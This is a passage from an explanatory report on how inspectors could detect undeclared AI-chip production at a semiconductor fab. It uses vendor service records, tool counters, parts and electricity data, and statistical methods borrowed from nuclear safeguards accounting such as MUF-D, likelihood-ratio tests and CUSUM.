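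| Software licences and upgrades | Vendor, fab | A false claim about a tool's speed or abilities |
| Repairs by the fab's own staff | Fab | Little, because the operator controls them |
| Recipes and lot numbers | Fab | Little, for the same reason |

The best public evidence that usage data leaves the fab comes from lithography light sources. ASML bills customers monthly for laser pulses, which it could not do without receiving the pulse count. Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* describes an earlier version of the service, in which Cymer monitored the lasers remotely around the clock and customers' costs rose with their wafer production. According to Cacouris, most chipmakers also use the data from Cymer's monitoring software, so the fab may have a second copy.

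ASML also seems to learn how much customers use its lithography machines, or scanners. Asianet Newsable's *ASML gains over 100% in a year* reports that customers processed more than 400,000 wafers in 2025 on ASML's newest type of machine, High-NA. The customers may have told ASML the figure. But 王 (2026), in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in late 2026 that servicing lets the company know accurately how its machines are running.

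Much less is public about what fabs withhold from vendors. A vendor's engineer can usually replace a part without knowing the customer's lot numbers or recipes. The vendor's files therefore probably show how much work a tool did and when, but not whether it was printing AI chips or phone chips.

### Two visits to one tool

Lithography machines need attention often enough to leave a useful series of readings. An April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, states that the immersion scanners in Chinese fabs need specialised maintenance about every six months. (Immersion scanners print through a thin layer of water and are the most advanced type China can import.)

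Suppose the vendor's reports for one of the illustrative fab's 15 lithography tools contain these invented readings of its lifetime wafer counter:

- 8 January 2024: 3,412,600
- 8 July 2024: 4,017,400

The tool made 604,800 passes between the visits. The altered log shows only 560,000 production passes for those 26 weeks, and the 3 percent allowance for rework and test wafers adds 16,800. So:

604,800 − 560,000 − 16,800 = 28,000 unexplained passes

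If every tool has the same surplus in both halves of the year, the total is 840,000. The allowance is as uncertain as before, so the operator can still claim that the 28,000 passes were rework. But the operator can no longer claim that the tool made only 576,800 passes, even if it has since changed both the log and the counter.

Changing the counter may even make matters worse for the operator. Suppose the operator hid production for three years, then turned this tool's counter back by 168,000 passes to match the altered log. The vendor last read the counter two months ago, and the tool has made about 201,600 passes since. The counter is now only about 33,600 above the vendor's reading, which suggests the tool was idle for most of those two months. The log, however, shows it working normally.

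An inspector may also need the output since a date that falls between two visits. If an agreement took effect on 1 April 2024, the tool had 84 days before that date and 98 days after it. At 200 wafers an hour, it could make at most 4,800 passes a day, or 403,200 before 1 April and 470,400 afterwards. The number of passes after 1 April must therefore lie between these limits:

604,800 − 403,200 = 201,600 at least, and 470,400 at most

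The limits are wider for faster tools. The American Enterprise Institute's report gives 275 to 330 wafers an hour for most of the immersion scanners that Chinese buyers acquired in 2024. At 330 wafers an hour, the tool could have made all 604,800 passes in 77 days, either before or after 1 April, so the two readings alone would not help. A reading taken during an unscheduled repair in late March would largely solve the problem.

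Upgrade records help the inspector decide which speed to assume for a tool. Photonics Online (2015) reports that Cymer offered its service customers an upgrade that gave older light sources the performance of a new model designed for faster scanners. An inspector who assumed an upgraded tool still ran at its original speed could set the upper limit too low.

The readings can also contain mistakes. An engineer who typed 4,071,400 instead of 4,017,400 in July would add 54,000 passes, almost twice the surplus in the example. But the next interval would be 54,000 passes short, and hidden production would not cause a matching shortfall like that.

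The inspector should also ask who took each reading. If the fab's staff emailed the number to the vendor, the vendor's file is only a copy of what the operator reported. Even a vendor engineer who reads the screen in person will record a false number if the operator lowered the counter before the visit. The operator would have had to do this before every visit since the hidden production began and adjust the tool's other counters too.

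### Parts as a rough guide

If the vendor has no counter readings, the inspector can try to estimate production from the parts it supplied. This is much weaker evidence. Suppose the vendor's experience with similar tools lets the inspector predict a fab's passes from its parts use to within 8 percent (one standard deviation). For the illustrative fab's hidden 5 percent:

5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations

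About 27 percent of honest fabs would show a surplus at least that large. The hidden production would have to reach 24 percent of declared production to stand out by 3 standard deviations.

Service spending is a worse guide to how many wafers a machine has processed than the number of parts. ASML's service and upgrade sales rose 26 percent in 2025, to €8.2 billion. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes this mainly to a larger number of installed machines, heavier use by some customers and more upgrades. Of these, only heavier use would mean that a given machine had processed more wafers. A fab that fears tighter export controls may also buy parts years before it needs them.

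The invoice may not list individual parts. According to *OnPulse Support Service* (2007), Cymer introduced its service partly to replace separate parts transactions with a single charge. The inspector should therefore ask for the vendor's warehouse records, which are more likely to list each part and its serial number.

Individual parts can sometimes be stronger evidence than the total. If the vendor replaced a laser module because it had worn out, the operator can't plausibly claim that the tool had hardly run since the previous replacement. An order for a part that fits none of the declared tools could be a sign of an undeclared tool.

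Outsiders can sometimes trace deliveries without the vendor's help. Reporters from the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked ASML about products that five customers had apparently received in 2024. The reporters had linked the customers to China's defence industry, and asked whether lithography machines needed the products to work and whether ASML had export licences for them.

### Getting the files from the vendor

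Service contracts commonly require vendors to keep customers' data confidential, and vendors that earn much of their revenue in China also have a commercial reason to stay silent. The House Select Committee on China's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025) gives China's share of five toolmakers' 2024 revenue: 44 percent at Tokyo Electron, 42 percent at Lam Research, 41 percent at KLA, and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials. China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen, and the company expects it to be about 20 percent in 2026 (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026).

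Even a legislature can have trouble getting documents from a company in its own country. In November 2024, the US House Select Committee on China asked the same five toolmakers for detailed information about their sales to China. In *Select Committee on China Calls Out Lam Research* (10 February 2025), the committee's two leaders said it was "unacceptable" that Lam had failed to provide documents by deadlines it had agreed to. The statement gives only the committee's side, and a missed deadline does not show that Lam was hiding anything. The committee mainly wanted sales information, whereas an inspector would ask for service histories of individual machines, which customers are likely to consider more sensitive.

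An AI agreement could require the operator to release its vendors from confidentiality when it declares its production. The vendors could then send a neutral body the serial numbers, dates and counter readings, but not descriptions of faults or settings. Governments that joined the agreement would also have to require vendors in their countries to provide this data, because a vendor might otherwise refuse in order to please its customer.

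### How export controls shorten the record

US toolmakers' service records for China's advanced fabs probably have few recent entries. McGuire told Congress that all US companies stopped on-site and virtual support at these fabs after the United States restricted Americans from servicing equipment there. The restrictions date from 2022, so the records may still cover earlier production.

Dutch and Japanese companies faced few such limits. In November 2025, according to McGuire, companies from allied countries still had staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC and Huawei sites. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reports that the United States urged the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had already sold to China.

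A US bill called the MATCH Act would go further. 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) explains that the bill's definition of servicing includes remote support, calibration, repair, fault diagnosis and software updates. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, after which the United States could impose its own restrictions on their companies. According to the article, China has about 343 ASML immersion scanners.

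The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Congress was considering attaching it to the annual defence bill, but IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego thought it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

A ban would stop vendors from taking new readings, but they would still have the old ones. If they recorded the counters on all 343 scanners at a final visit, they would have each machine's total up to that day. An inspector could compare those totals with the machines' counters years later, provided the machines still had the same controllers.

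The inspector would also have to find the machines, and the address in a vendor's file may be out of date because it is hard to check where tools in China have gone. According to a congressional letter quoted in a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China, US officials need permission from the Chinese authorities for these checks, may wait weeks or months for a visit, and are escorted by Chinese security personnel. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) also notes that the US Commerce Department has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China.

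Repairs by other companies create further gaps in the vendor's records. The House committee cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese fabs were using second-hand components and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines, well enough to sustain production of advanced phone and AI chips. ASML's files might not record the repairs or the machines' new capabilities. If a fab buys a machine second-hand, the foreign service records may end with the previous owner, although the last reading would still give the inspector a starting point.

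Chinese toolmakers' service records may be complete, but if the Chinese state were behind the deception, it could order the companies to change them. According to McGuire, these companies had 14 percent of the Chinese market in 2023. The House committee reports that China is moving domestic etching, deposition and cleaning tools onto more advanced production lines. The American Enterprise Institute writes that SMIC has been testing a lithography tool originally designed for older chips.

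The operator could exploit such a mixture. Suppose five of the illustrative fab's 15 lithography tools have no foreign service history, and the operator runs all the hidden passes on those five. Each makes an extra 168,000 passes a year, 15 percent more than the log shows. The foreign vendor's readings for the other ten match the log. The inspector would have to read the five tools' counters directly and look for other evidence of what they did.

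### Should foreign companies keep servicing the tools?

Those who want to restrict servicing mainly want China to make fewer advanced chips. The American Enterprise Institute's report argues that China's existing scanners could run indefinitely if ASML keeps maintaining them, which would undermine limits on new sales. It concedes that a servicing ban could reduce ASML's revenue, cause friction with the Netherlands and lead China to retaliate.

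ASML and the Dutch government object on different grounds. Fouquet says that if ASML leaves, another company will immediately start servicing the machines and ASML will lose control over them. Zhang reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the MATCH Act would speed up the development of competing Chinese technology. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". ASML has an obvious financial interest in the outcome, but its predictions could still be right.

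The two sides also disagree about whether the scanners would keep working. McGuire thinks China probably could not operate its older ASML scanners without ASML's help. Fouquet says fabs have kept running normally after other toolmakers stopped servicing their equipment, though scanners may be harder to maintain than those tools. A ban would leave the inspector with fewer new wafers to count if McGuire is right, but if Fouquet is right, production would continue and foreign companies would no longer record it. A government might still accept poorer records in return for even a modest fall in output.

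### If the fab accuses the vendor

An operator confronted with a vendor's reading could reply that the vendor or its government invented it. To support this claim, Chinese officials could cite a 2025 Dutch book about ASML. According to 3DTested's *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*, the book alleges that ASML's chief executive proposed continuing to service Chinese customers' machines while having engineers report on those customers. ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls any reference to such an offer factually incorrect and significantly misleading.

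The United States has also distrusted ASML. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, June 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary told ASML that one of its EUV lithography machines might be operating in China. The US government published no evidence. ASML denied ever shipping one there and argued that a 180-tonne machine that needs constant servicing could hardly run without its knowledge.

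That argument is reasonable for machines ASML built, but ASML's service files could not reveal a machine that someone else made. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) mentions an earlier Reuters report that Chinese scientists had developed a prototype EUV machine, built by a team of former ASML engineers.

Counter readings alone may not show whether the fab or the vendor falsified its records. When the operator turned its counter back by 168,000 passes, the tool seemed to have done too little work since the vendor's last visit. An honest fab's tool would show a similar shortfall if someone at the vendor had added about that number to the old readings. The inspector therefore needs records that both companies handled at the time, such as a service report signed by the fab's staff.

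Bills are useful for the same reason. If the fab pays for laser pulses monthly, a vendor inventing a year of extra use on 15 tools would have to change 180 monthly counts as well as the service reports. The fab would still have its bills, and both companies' banks might have records of what it paid. If the vendor's current file shows 5 percent more pulses than the fab paid for, the inspector should suspect the file.

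When a scanner's light source comes from a different vendor, that vendor's service records can provide another check. Cymer stated in its 2011 annual filing that it supplied light sources for scanners made by ASML, Canon and Nikon. Nikon and Cymer may therefore have separate evidence of the same work on a Nikon scanner with a Cymer laser. Records from ASML and Cymer are less independent of each other, because ASML now owns Cymer.

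Vendors could also regularly publish hash commitments to their service databases, so that an operator could not credibly accuse them of changing old readings in response to a dispute.

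## Combining the comparisons into a single test

Each of these comparisons gives an inspector an estimate of how much more the fab made than its execution log shows. In the illustrative fab, only the tool counters give a clear answer. The resist, replacement parts and electricity each show a surplus that many honest fabs would also show. Combining the sources gives stronger evidence than any one of them, but how much stronger depends on the method and on whether the sources share a mistake. Nuclear inspectors have studied this problem since the 1970s because they also have to check an operator's books against imprecise measurements.

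### How false figures balance the books

Nuclear accounting begins with material unaccounted for (MUF), which comes entirely from the operator's own records:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

According to the US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material unaccounted for* (MUF), a plant that handles only countable items should have zero MUF, and any other value needs investigation. If a plant handles bulk material such as powder or liquid, measurement errors make some MUF normal. In a fab, blank wafers are countable items and photoresist is a bulk material.

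An operator who secretly removes material can leave the gap in the books and hope that it passes for measurement error. Or it can enter false figures that close the gap. To catch false figures, inspectors measure a sample of the items themselves and calculate a second quantity, D. For one class of items:

D = number of items × average of (operator's figure − inspector's figure)

The D for the whole plant is the sum of the D values for all classes, with a minus sign for shipments and closing stock, as in the MUF formula.

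The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives the example of a plant that opens with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should have 700 left. The operator secretly removes 100. If the operator reports the true closing stock of 600, MUF is 100 and D is zero. If it reports 700, MUF is zero, but the inspector finds only 600 units, so D is −100. If it overstates shipments by 20 and closing stock by 30, MUF is 50 and D is −50. In all three cases, MUF − D is 100, the amount the operator took.

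The same arithmetic works for wafers. Suppose the illustrative fab begins and ends the year with 20,000 blank product wafers, receives 252,000 and logs 240,000 wafer starts. The blanks are long gone, so the inspector uses the supplier's delivery records instead of measuring them.

| Deliveries in the fab's books | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 252,000 (true) | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 246,000 | 6,000 | −6,000 | 12,000 |
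| 240,000 | 0 | −12,000 | 12,000 |

The method covers only what the operator makes available for inspection, a limit the IAEA manual states for nuclear material. If the fab and its supplier both leave out the 12,000 wafers, MUF and D are zero.

Sampling adds another difficulty. Suppose the supplier made 1,008 deliveries of 250 wafers each, and the fab left 48 of them out of its books. An inspector who checks 20 deliveries at random has a 37 percent chance of picking none of the 48, in which case D is zero. If the sample contains one of them, D is −12,600, and if it contains two, D is −25,200. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns about this effect. Falsification widens the spread of D, so an inspector who assumes the spread found at an honest plant can greatly overestimate the chance of detection. A fab inspector can avoid the problem by checking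 all 1,008 deliveries, since comparing two lists costs much less than measuring plutonium.

### Two tests or one

The simplest procedure is to test MUF and D separately and raise an alarm if either is too large. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, analysed this approach for a plant near Buffalo, New York, that reprocessed used reactor fuel. They knew of ways to combine the two figures, but thought inspectors would prefer separate tests because these give an immediate idea of where a discrepancy came from.

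Separate tests can miss a loss that the operator has only partly covered up, since neither figure may be large enough to trigger an alarm. A likelihood-ratio test uses both figures together:

likelihood ratio = probability of the data under the best-fitting loss and falsification ÷ probability of the data if the operator is honest

The inspector raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a limit that an honest operator would rarely reach.

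*The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion* (Goldman and Beedgen, 1982) compares separate tests with a likelihood-ratio test at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning that one honest operator in 20 would trigger an alarm. In one example, the operator's figures show 1 kilogram missing and the inspector's show 3 kilograms, each with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. The separate tests raise no alarm, but the likelihood-ratio test does.

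They also calculated how often each method would detect a given loss, assuming the operator and inspector measured equally well. In one case, the operator took three standard deviations' worth of material and covered two of them with false data. The separate tests would detect this loss 38 percent of the time, and the likelihood-ratio test 88 percent. For a loss of two standard deviations with one covered, the rates were 22 and 61 percent.

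The combined test's advantage depends on the quality of the inspector's data. When the inspector's errors were four times the operator's and false data covered the entire loss of three standard deviations, the separate tests did slightly better than the combined test, at 16 percent against 13 percent. A fab inspector may be in a similar position, because outsiders' records are often less precise than the fab's own.

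Testing MUF − D is a simpler way to combine the figures. The operator's measurement errors affect both MUF and D, so subtracting D from MUF removes much of their effect. For a uranium fuel plant in the IAEA manual, the standard deviation is 212 kilograms for MUF, 293 for D and 202 for MUF − D.

The manual then assumes that the operator chooses the best mixture of open loss and false data. With checks on individual items included, an operator taking 1,500 kilograms of uranium would escape detection about 7 percent of the time if the inspector tested MUF − D, and at least 9.5 percent of the time if the inspector tested MUF and D separately. At a plutonium plant, an operator taking 8 kilograms would escape about 59 percent of the time against MUF − D and at least 77 percent against separate tests.

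An inspector can use a joint test to decide whether to raise an alarm and still look at the separate figures to find the cause.

### Weighting the fab's sources

The fab inspector has more than two figures, and they differ greatly in precision. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the likelihood-ratio test reduces to a weighted average in which each source counts in proportion to 1 ÷ σ², where σ is its standard deviation:

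combined surplus = sum of (surplus ÷ σ²) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ σ²)

combined standard deviation = 1 ÷ √(sum of (1 ÷ σ²))

The table gives the weights for the illustrative fab. Every surplus is a percentage of declared output. The electricity figure is 10 percent because a 3 percent variation in the yearly bill corresponds to 10 percent of output if only 30 percent of consumption varies with production.

| Source | Standard deviation | 1 ÷ σ² | Weight |
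|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counters | 1% | 1.0000 | 91.9% |
| Resist | 4% | 0.0625 | 5.7% |
| Replacement parts | 8% | 0.0156 | 1.4% |
| Electricity | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.9% |

The third column adds up to 1.0881, so:

combined standard deviation = 1 ÷ √1.0881 = 0.96 percent

5 ÷ 0.96 = 5.2 standard deviations

Real sources would not all show exactly 5 percent. Suppose the counters show a surplus of 5.6 percent, the resist 2 percent, the parts 11 percent and the electricity −4 percent. The combined surplus is then 5.4 percent. The electricity result, though negative, is consistent with the combined figure because it is less than one of its own standard deviations away.

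The counters do nearly all the work. Without them, the third column adds up to only 0.0881:

combined standard deviation = 1 ÷ √0.0881 = 3.4 percent

5 ÷ 3.4 = 1.5 standard deviations

At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the inspector raises an alarm when the estimated surplus exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, which here is about 5.5 percent. The true surplus is slightly below that, so the inspector detects it only if chance errors push the estimate above the threshold, which has a probability of about 44 percent.

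That is still better than testing the three weak sources one at a time. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 5 percent, the inspector would have to limit each test's rate to about 1.7 percent. The chance that at least one test detected the hidden wafers would then be 29 percent.

All four standard deviations are assumptions, because no fab has published the data needed to measure them. The counter figure matters most. If it were 2 percent instead of 1, the hidden output would stand out by 2.9 standard deviations instead of 5.2, and at 3 percent by only 2.2. Nuclear inspectors have a milder version of the same problem. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) shows that the agency has to estimate its measurement errors from past inspections. In the paper's simulations, four pairs of past measurements were probably too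 few for a useful estimate.

### When every source is wrong in the same way

The weighted average assumes that the sources make independent mistakes, so that one source's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. A shared error shifts all of them in the same direction, and averaging does not remove it. Burr and colleagues describe the equivalent in nuclear measurements. For the average of n measurements:

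variance = random variance ÷ n + systematic variance

Taking more measurements shrinks the first term but has no effect on the second.

In a fab, shared errors can come from any figure that the inspector uses to interpret several sources. For example, if a fab honestly reworks more wafers than the inspector allows for, its counters, resist purchases and laser parts will all show a surplus. The 1 percent uncertainty in the counters is mostly uncertainty about rework and testing, so the counters and the resist are not fully independent even in the basic example.

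The operator can also create a shared error by supplying a false baseline. Suppose it pads the log so that each wafer seems to need 72 lithography passes instead of 70. The 17.64 million passes the tools actually made then correspond to 245,000 wafers, and the apparent surplus falls from 12,000 wafers to 5,000. The resist estimate falls in the same way, because the inspector also divides resist use by the number of passes per wafer, so the two sources would agree on a wrong figure.

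Suppose the inspector thinks such an error could shift every source by 3 percent (one standard deviation). Without the counters:

total standard deviation = √(3.4² + 3²) = 4.5 percent

The 5 percent surplus is now 1.1 standard deviations, and the chance of detecting it falls from 44 to about 30 percent. If the shared error affects the counters too, the total standard deviation for all four sources rises from 0.96 to 3.1 percent, and the chance of detection falls from over 99.9 to 48 percent. Even an unlimited number of otherwise perfectly precise sources would raise that chance to only 51 percent if they all had the same 3 percent error.

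### A reactor operator who misstates the power

A study of nuclear reactors shows how much damage a slightly false baseline can do. Reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through shielding, so a detector outside the core can count them. The rate depends on the reactor's power and on its fuel, because plutonium fission produces fewer detectable antineutrinos than uranium fission. An inspector can therefore compare the count with a prediction based on the operator's declared power and fuel.

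*Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (Bulaevskaya and Bernstein, 2010) simulated an operator removing 73 kilograms of plutonium from a reactor at San Onofre in California and putting in fresh uranium fuel. The simulation assumed a detector that counted about 2,000 antineutrinos a day. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 90 days of data revealed the swap 95 percent of the time.

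They then supposed that the operator overstated the reactor's power by 1 percent. This raised the predicted count, so the extra antineutrinos from the uranium looked normal. The chance of detection after 90 days fell from 95 to 23 percent. It recovered to 56 percent after 250 days and to at least 99 percent after 500 days, roughly a full fuel cycle. (The paper gives 99 percent in a table and 99.99 percent in the text.)

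Waiting helped because the two causes have different effects over time. A constant overstatement of power raises the prediction by the same proportion every day, while the effect of the missing plutonium changes as the fuel burns. The detection rate was therefore higher in the last 250 days of the cycle (73 percent) than in the first 250 (56 percent). A fab has no equivalent of burning fuel, so if an operator hides 5 percent of output and exaggerates rework every month, more months of data will not separate the two.

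An error in the detector did even more harm than a false power figure. When the detector undercounted by 1 percent, the detection rate at 90 days fell to 0.4 percent. Adjusting the readings to match the prediction over the first 20 days raised the rate to only 12 percent at 90 days, but to 96 percent at 250 days. Comparing the readings with those from an earlier cycle that inspectors knew to be normal worked best. It cancelled the detector's error completely and restored the original rate of 95 percent.

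A fab inspector can do the same with a year before the operator had a reason to lie. If the shared 3 percent error was the same in both years, subtracting the earlier surplus from the later one removes it. But each year also has its own random errors, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times that of a single year. With all four sources:

√2 × 0.96 = 1.36 percent

5 ÷ 1.36 = 3.7 standard deviations

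The subtraction raises the chance of detection from 48 to 98 percent when the counters are included. Without them, it lowers the chance slightly, from 30 to 28 percent, because the extra random error outweighs the benefit. The method also fails if the operator was already hiding wafers in the earlier year, or if a new product has changed the normal amount of rework.

### False alarms

An agreement would involve many tests, so even a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce regular false alarms. If inspectors tested 20 honest fabs once a year, they would wrongly raise an alarm at about one of them every year. Raising the threshold to 3 standard deviations would cut this to about one false alarm in 37 years. With all four sources and no shared error, the inspectors would still detect the illustrative fab's hidden output 99 percent of the time. Without the counters, they would detect it only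 6 or 7 percent of the time.

Testing each tool every month produces many more false alarms. Fifteen lithography tools over 12 months give 180 tests, and with a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each test, an honest fab would trigger about nine alarms a year. The inspector should instead set the false-alarm rate for the whole inspection and divide it among the tests. Avenhaus (1981) did this for the tests of MUF and D in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*. Dividing 5 percent by 180 leaves 0.028 percent for each test, which raises the threshold to about 3.5 standard deviations.

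Bulaevskaya and Bernstein used a less strict correction, the false discovery rate procedure, for the three features of their antineutrino curve. An inspector checking 15 tools would calculate for each one the probability that a tool with honest records would show a surplus at least as large, then rank these probabilities from smallest to largest. The limit for the smallest is 5 percent ÷ 15, or 0.33 percent, and the limit for the next is twice that, then three times, and so on. The inspector finds the last tool in the ranking whose probability is within its limit, and flags it and every tool ranked before it. This is useful if the operator has spread the hidden work over several tools, because each one that stands out makes the limit for the next less strict.

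Dividing the data also weakens the test for the fab as a whole. The IAEA manual reports a proof that splitting a material balance into shorter periods or smaller areas lowers the overall chance of detecting a loss. In the illustrative fab, if the errors are independent from month to month, the hidden output stands out by 1.5 standard deviations in a typical month and 5.2 for the year. Twelve monthly tests with a total false-alarm rate of 5 percent would detect it 81 percent of the time, while a single annual test would detect it almost every time.

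Smaller tests are still useful because monthly tests can detect falsification sooner, and tests of individual tools can show where the extra work took place. They can also catch a falsification that is small overall but concentrated in one place. If the operator hid 168,000 passes and ran them all on one tool, the fab's total would be 1 percent too high, about one standard deviation, but that tool's counter would be 15 percent too high.

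Krieger, Bevill and colleagues study a similar combination for nuclear inspections in *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests and the stratum D-statistic*. The IAEA's sampling plans assume that inspectors compare items one at a time, but the D-statistic is better at detecting small falsifications spread over many items. A fab inspector should likewise test both the individual tools and the total, splitting the 5 percent between the two tests.

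### Small amounts over many years

An operator could stay below the annual threshold by hiding less output per year. If the illustrative fab hid only 1 percent of its declared output, an annual test with all four sources would detect it 27 percent of the time. If each year's errors were independent, a single test of five years' data would raise the detection rate to 75 percent. But with a constant shared error of 1 percent, the hidden output would stay below one standard deviation no matter how many years of data the inspector added.

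The inspector may not know when the hidden production began, so a fixed five-year period could include several honest years. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) avoids this by keeping a running score:

new score = the larger of zero and (old score + this month's surplus − reference value)

The inspector can set the reference value to half the surplus that would matter. For a surplus of 5 percent, that is 2.5. If five successive months show surpluses of 1, 6, 4, 7 and 5 percent, the monthly scores are 0, 3.5, 5, 9.5 and 12. An alarm level of 10 would therefore trigger an alarm in the fifth month, although no single month was conclusive. A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect hidden production.

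Yılmaz, Hou and Hero (2016), in *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations*, tested several versions of this method on a simulated uranium enrichment plant. The inspector could see only the time between shipments and the plant's average power consumption. During about one shipment in five, the plant secretly made a kilogram of highly enriched uranium. It ran at about 1 percent more power on its low setting so that the shipment would not be noticeably late.

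When an operator divided an increase in total energy between shipment times and power, scores that tracked the two measurements separately took a long time to detect it. Only a score that modelled them together detected it with a reasonable delay. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the joint score could pick up the increase in the total. An inspector might similarly combine a lithography tool's wafer count with its laser pulse count to detect an operator who had lowered each only slightly.

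The simulation assumed 1,000 earlier shipments that the inspector knew to be honest. A fab that had hidden wafers since it opened would have no such shipments, and the CUSUM would treat its false records as normal. *International safeguards for a MOX facility* (1989), a Los Alamos report on nuclear safeguards, also develops sequential methods, using MUF − D to detect falsification that continues over a long time.

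### An operator who knows the test

An operator that knows how the inspector will weight the sources will try hardest to falsify the counters, because they have 92 percent of the weight. If it lowers them to match the altered log and leaves everything else alone, the counters show no surplus and the other sources still show 5 percent. The combined surplus is then:

(0 × 1.0000 + 5 × 0.0881) ÷ 1.0881 = 0.4 percent

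The average would make the fab look honest. The inspector would have been more likely to detect the falsification by ignoring the counters and testing only the weak sources.

The weights should therefore reflect both how precise a record is and who could have altered it. An inspector can run the test once with all the sources and once without those the operator controls, using a lower false-alarm rate for each run. The inspector should also test whether the sources agree with one another. Here the counters differ from the other three sources by 5 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percent, so the test would often fail to distinguish the disagreement from chance. Counter readings from a vendor's old service reports would help much more, because they are nearly as precise as the fab's own readings and the operator could not have changed them later.

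Keeping the threshold secret is a poor defence, since an operator may learn or guess it. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic instead assume that the operator knows the test and chooses the strategy least likely to be detected. The inspector then picks the thresholds that maximise this minimum chance of detection. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic call the result the guaranteed probability of detection. In their example, the operator does best by dividing the theft between open loss and false data roughly in proportion to the standard deviations of MUF and D.

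For a fab, the inspector could list the falsifications the operator could plausibly carry out, calculate the chance of detecting each one, and report the lowest chance. This result would look less impressive than the 5.2 standard deviations in the worked example, which assumes that nobody tampered with the counters. It would also depend on whether the list was complete.

### How many chips matter

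A standard such as "3 standard deviations" does not say how many chips an operator could hide. The inspector should start from the number of hidden chips that would matter under the agreement and work back to the precision needed. Burr and colleagues give the rule for nuclear material. For a 95 percent chance of detection and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent:

required standard deviation = smallest quantity that matters ÷ 3.3

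The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a nuclear explosive. No comparable figure exists for AI chips, so governments would have to negotiate one.

The rule can also be used in reverse to calculate how much a given test would reliably detect. The last column of the table uses the figures given earlier for the illustrative fab, 34.2 working dies per wafer start and two dies per processor.

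| Evidence | Combined standard deviation | Chance of detecting 5% hidden output | Processors the fab must hide in a year for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 0.96% | Over 99.9% | 130,000 |
| All four, with a 3% shared error | 3.1% | 48% | 430,000 |
| No counters | 3.4% | 44% | 460,000 |
| No counters, with a 3% shared error | 4.5% | 30% | 610,000 |

Suppose an agreement set the limit at 10,000 processors. The illustrative fab could make that many from about 585 wafers, or 0.24 percent of its declared output. To detect a discrepancy that small, the inspector would need a combined standard deviation of about 0.07 percent. At the uranium plant in the IAEA manual, the standard deviation of MUF was 0.089 percent of input, well below the 0.3 percent that the agency then set as its standard for such plants. A fab inspector working from old counters and invoices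 has little chance of matching that precision.

Accounting also becomes less effective as a fab gets larger. An uncertainty of 1 percent covers twice as many chips at a fab with twice the output, while the number of chips that matters stays the same. The IAEA manual makes the same point about nuclear plants.

The inspector should report a range as well as whether the test raised an alarm. The manual compares this range with zero and with the quantity that matters, which is 8 kilograms in its plutonium example. The estimated loss in that example is 7.8 kilograms, with a 90 percent range from 0.3 to 15.4. The range excludes zero, so some material is probably missing, but the loss could be above or below 8 kilograms.

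For the fab whose four sources gave a combined surplus of 5.4 percent, the 95 percent range is 3.5 to 7.3 percent, or about 144,000 to 298,000 processors. If the limit were 100,000 processors, the whole range would be above it. If it were 200,000, the inspector could conclude that the fab had probably made undeclared wafers, but not that it had broken the limit. These ranges don't account for error in the yield.

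## Deciding between error, lost records and forgery

After an alarm, the inspector knows that the records disagree by more than chance usually allows, but not why. Inspectors in other fields often find a mundane cause. The IAEA (1993) told the UN Security Council that states make many errors in their nuclear reports and that closer investigation normally clears them up. A fab inspector who skips this investigation will accuse honest operators, but letting it run for years gives a forger time to improve the story.

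### Ruling out mistakes

The illustrative fab's lithography counters showed 840,000 passes that neither the log nor the allowance explained. Before asking about hidden wafers, the inspector should recheck the comparison by finding out exactly what the counters count. A tool that exposes a layer twice, with two photomasks, may add two to its counter each time, so an honest fab with three or four such layers out of 70 could show a surplus of 4 to 6 percent. The inspector could settle this by reading the toolmaker's manual or watching one lot go through.

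The dates and times also have to match. Many companies keep their accounts by the week, so some of their years have 53 weeks. Comparing 53 weeks of counter readings with 52 weeks of log entries creates a false surplus of 1.9 percent. A clock that is eight hours off changes a yearly total by only about 0.1 percent, but it can make a tool's sensor readings seem to contradict the log all day.

If the arithmetic is right, the inspector can look for an event that would explain the discrepancy without forgery. The table lists some common patterns.

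| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
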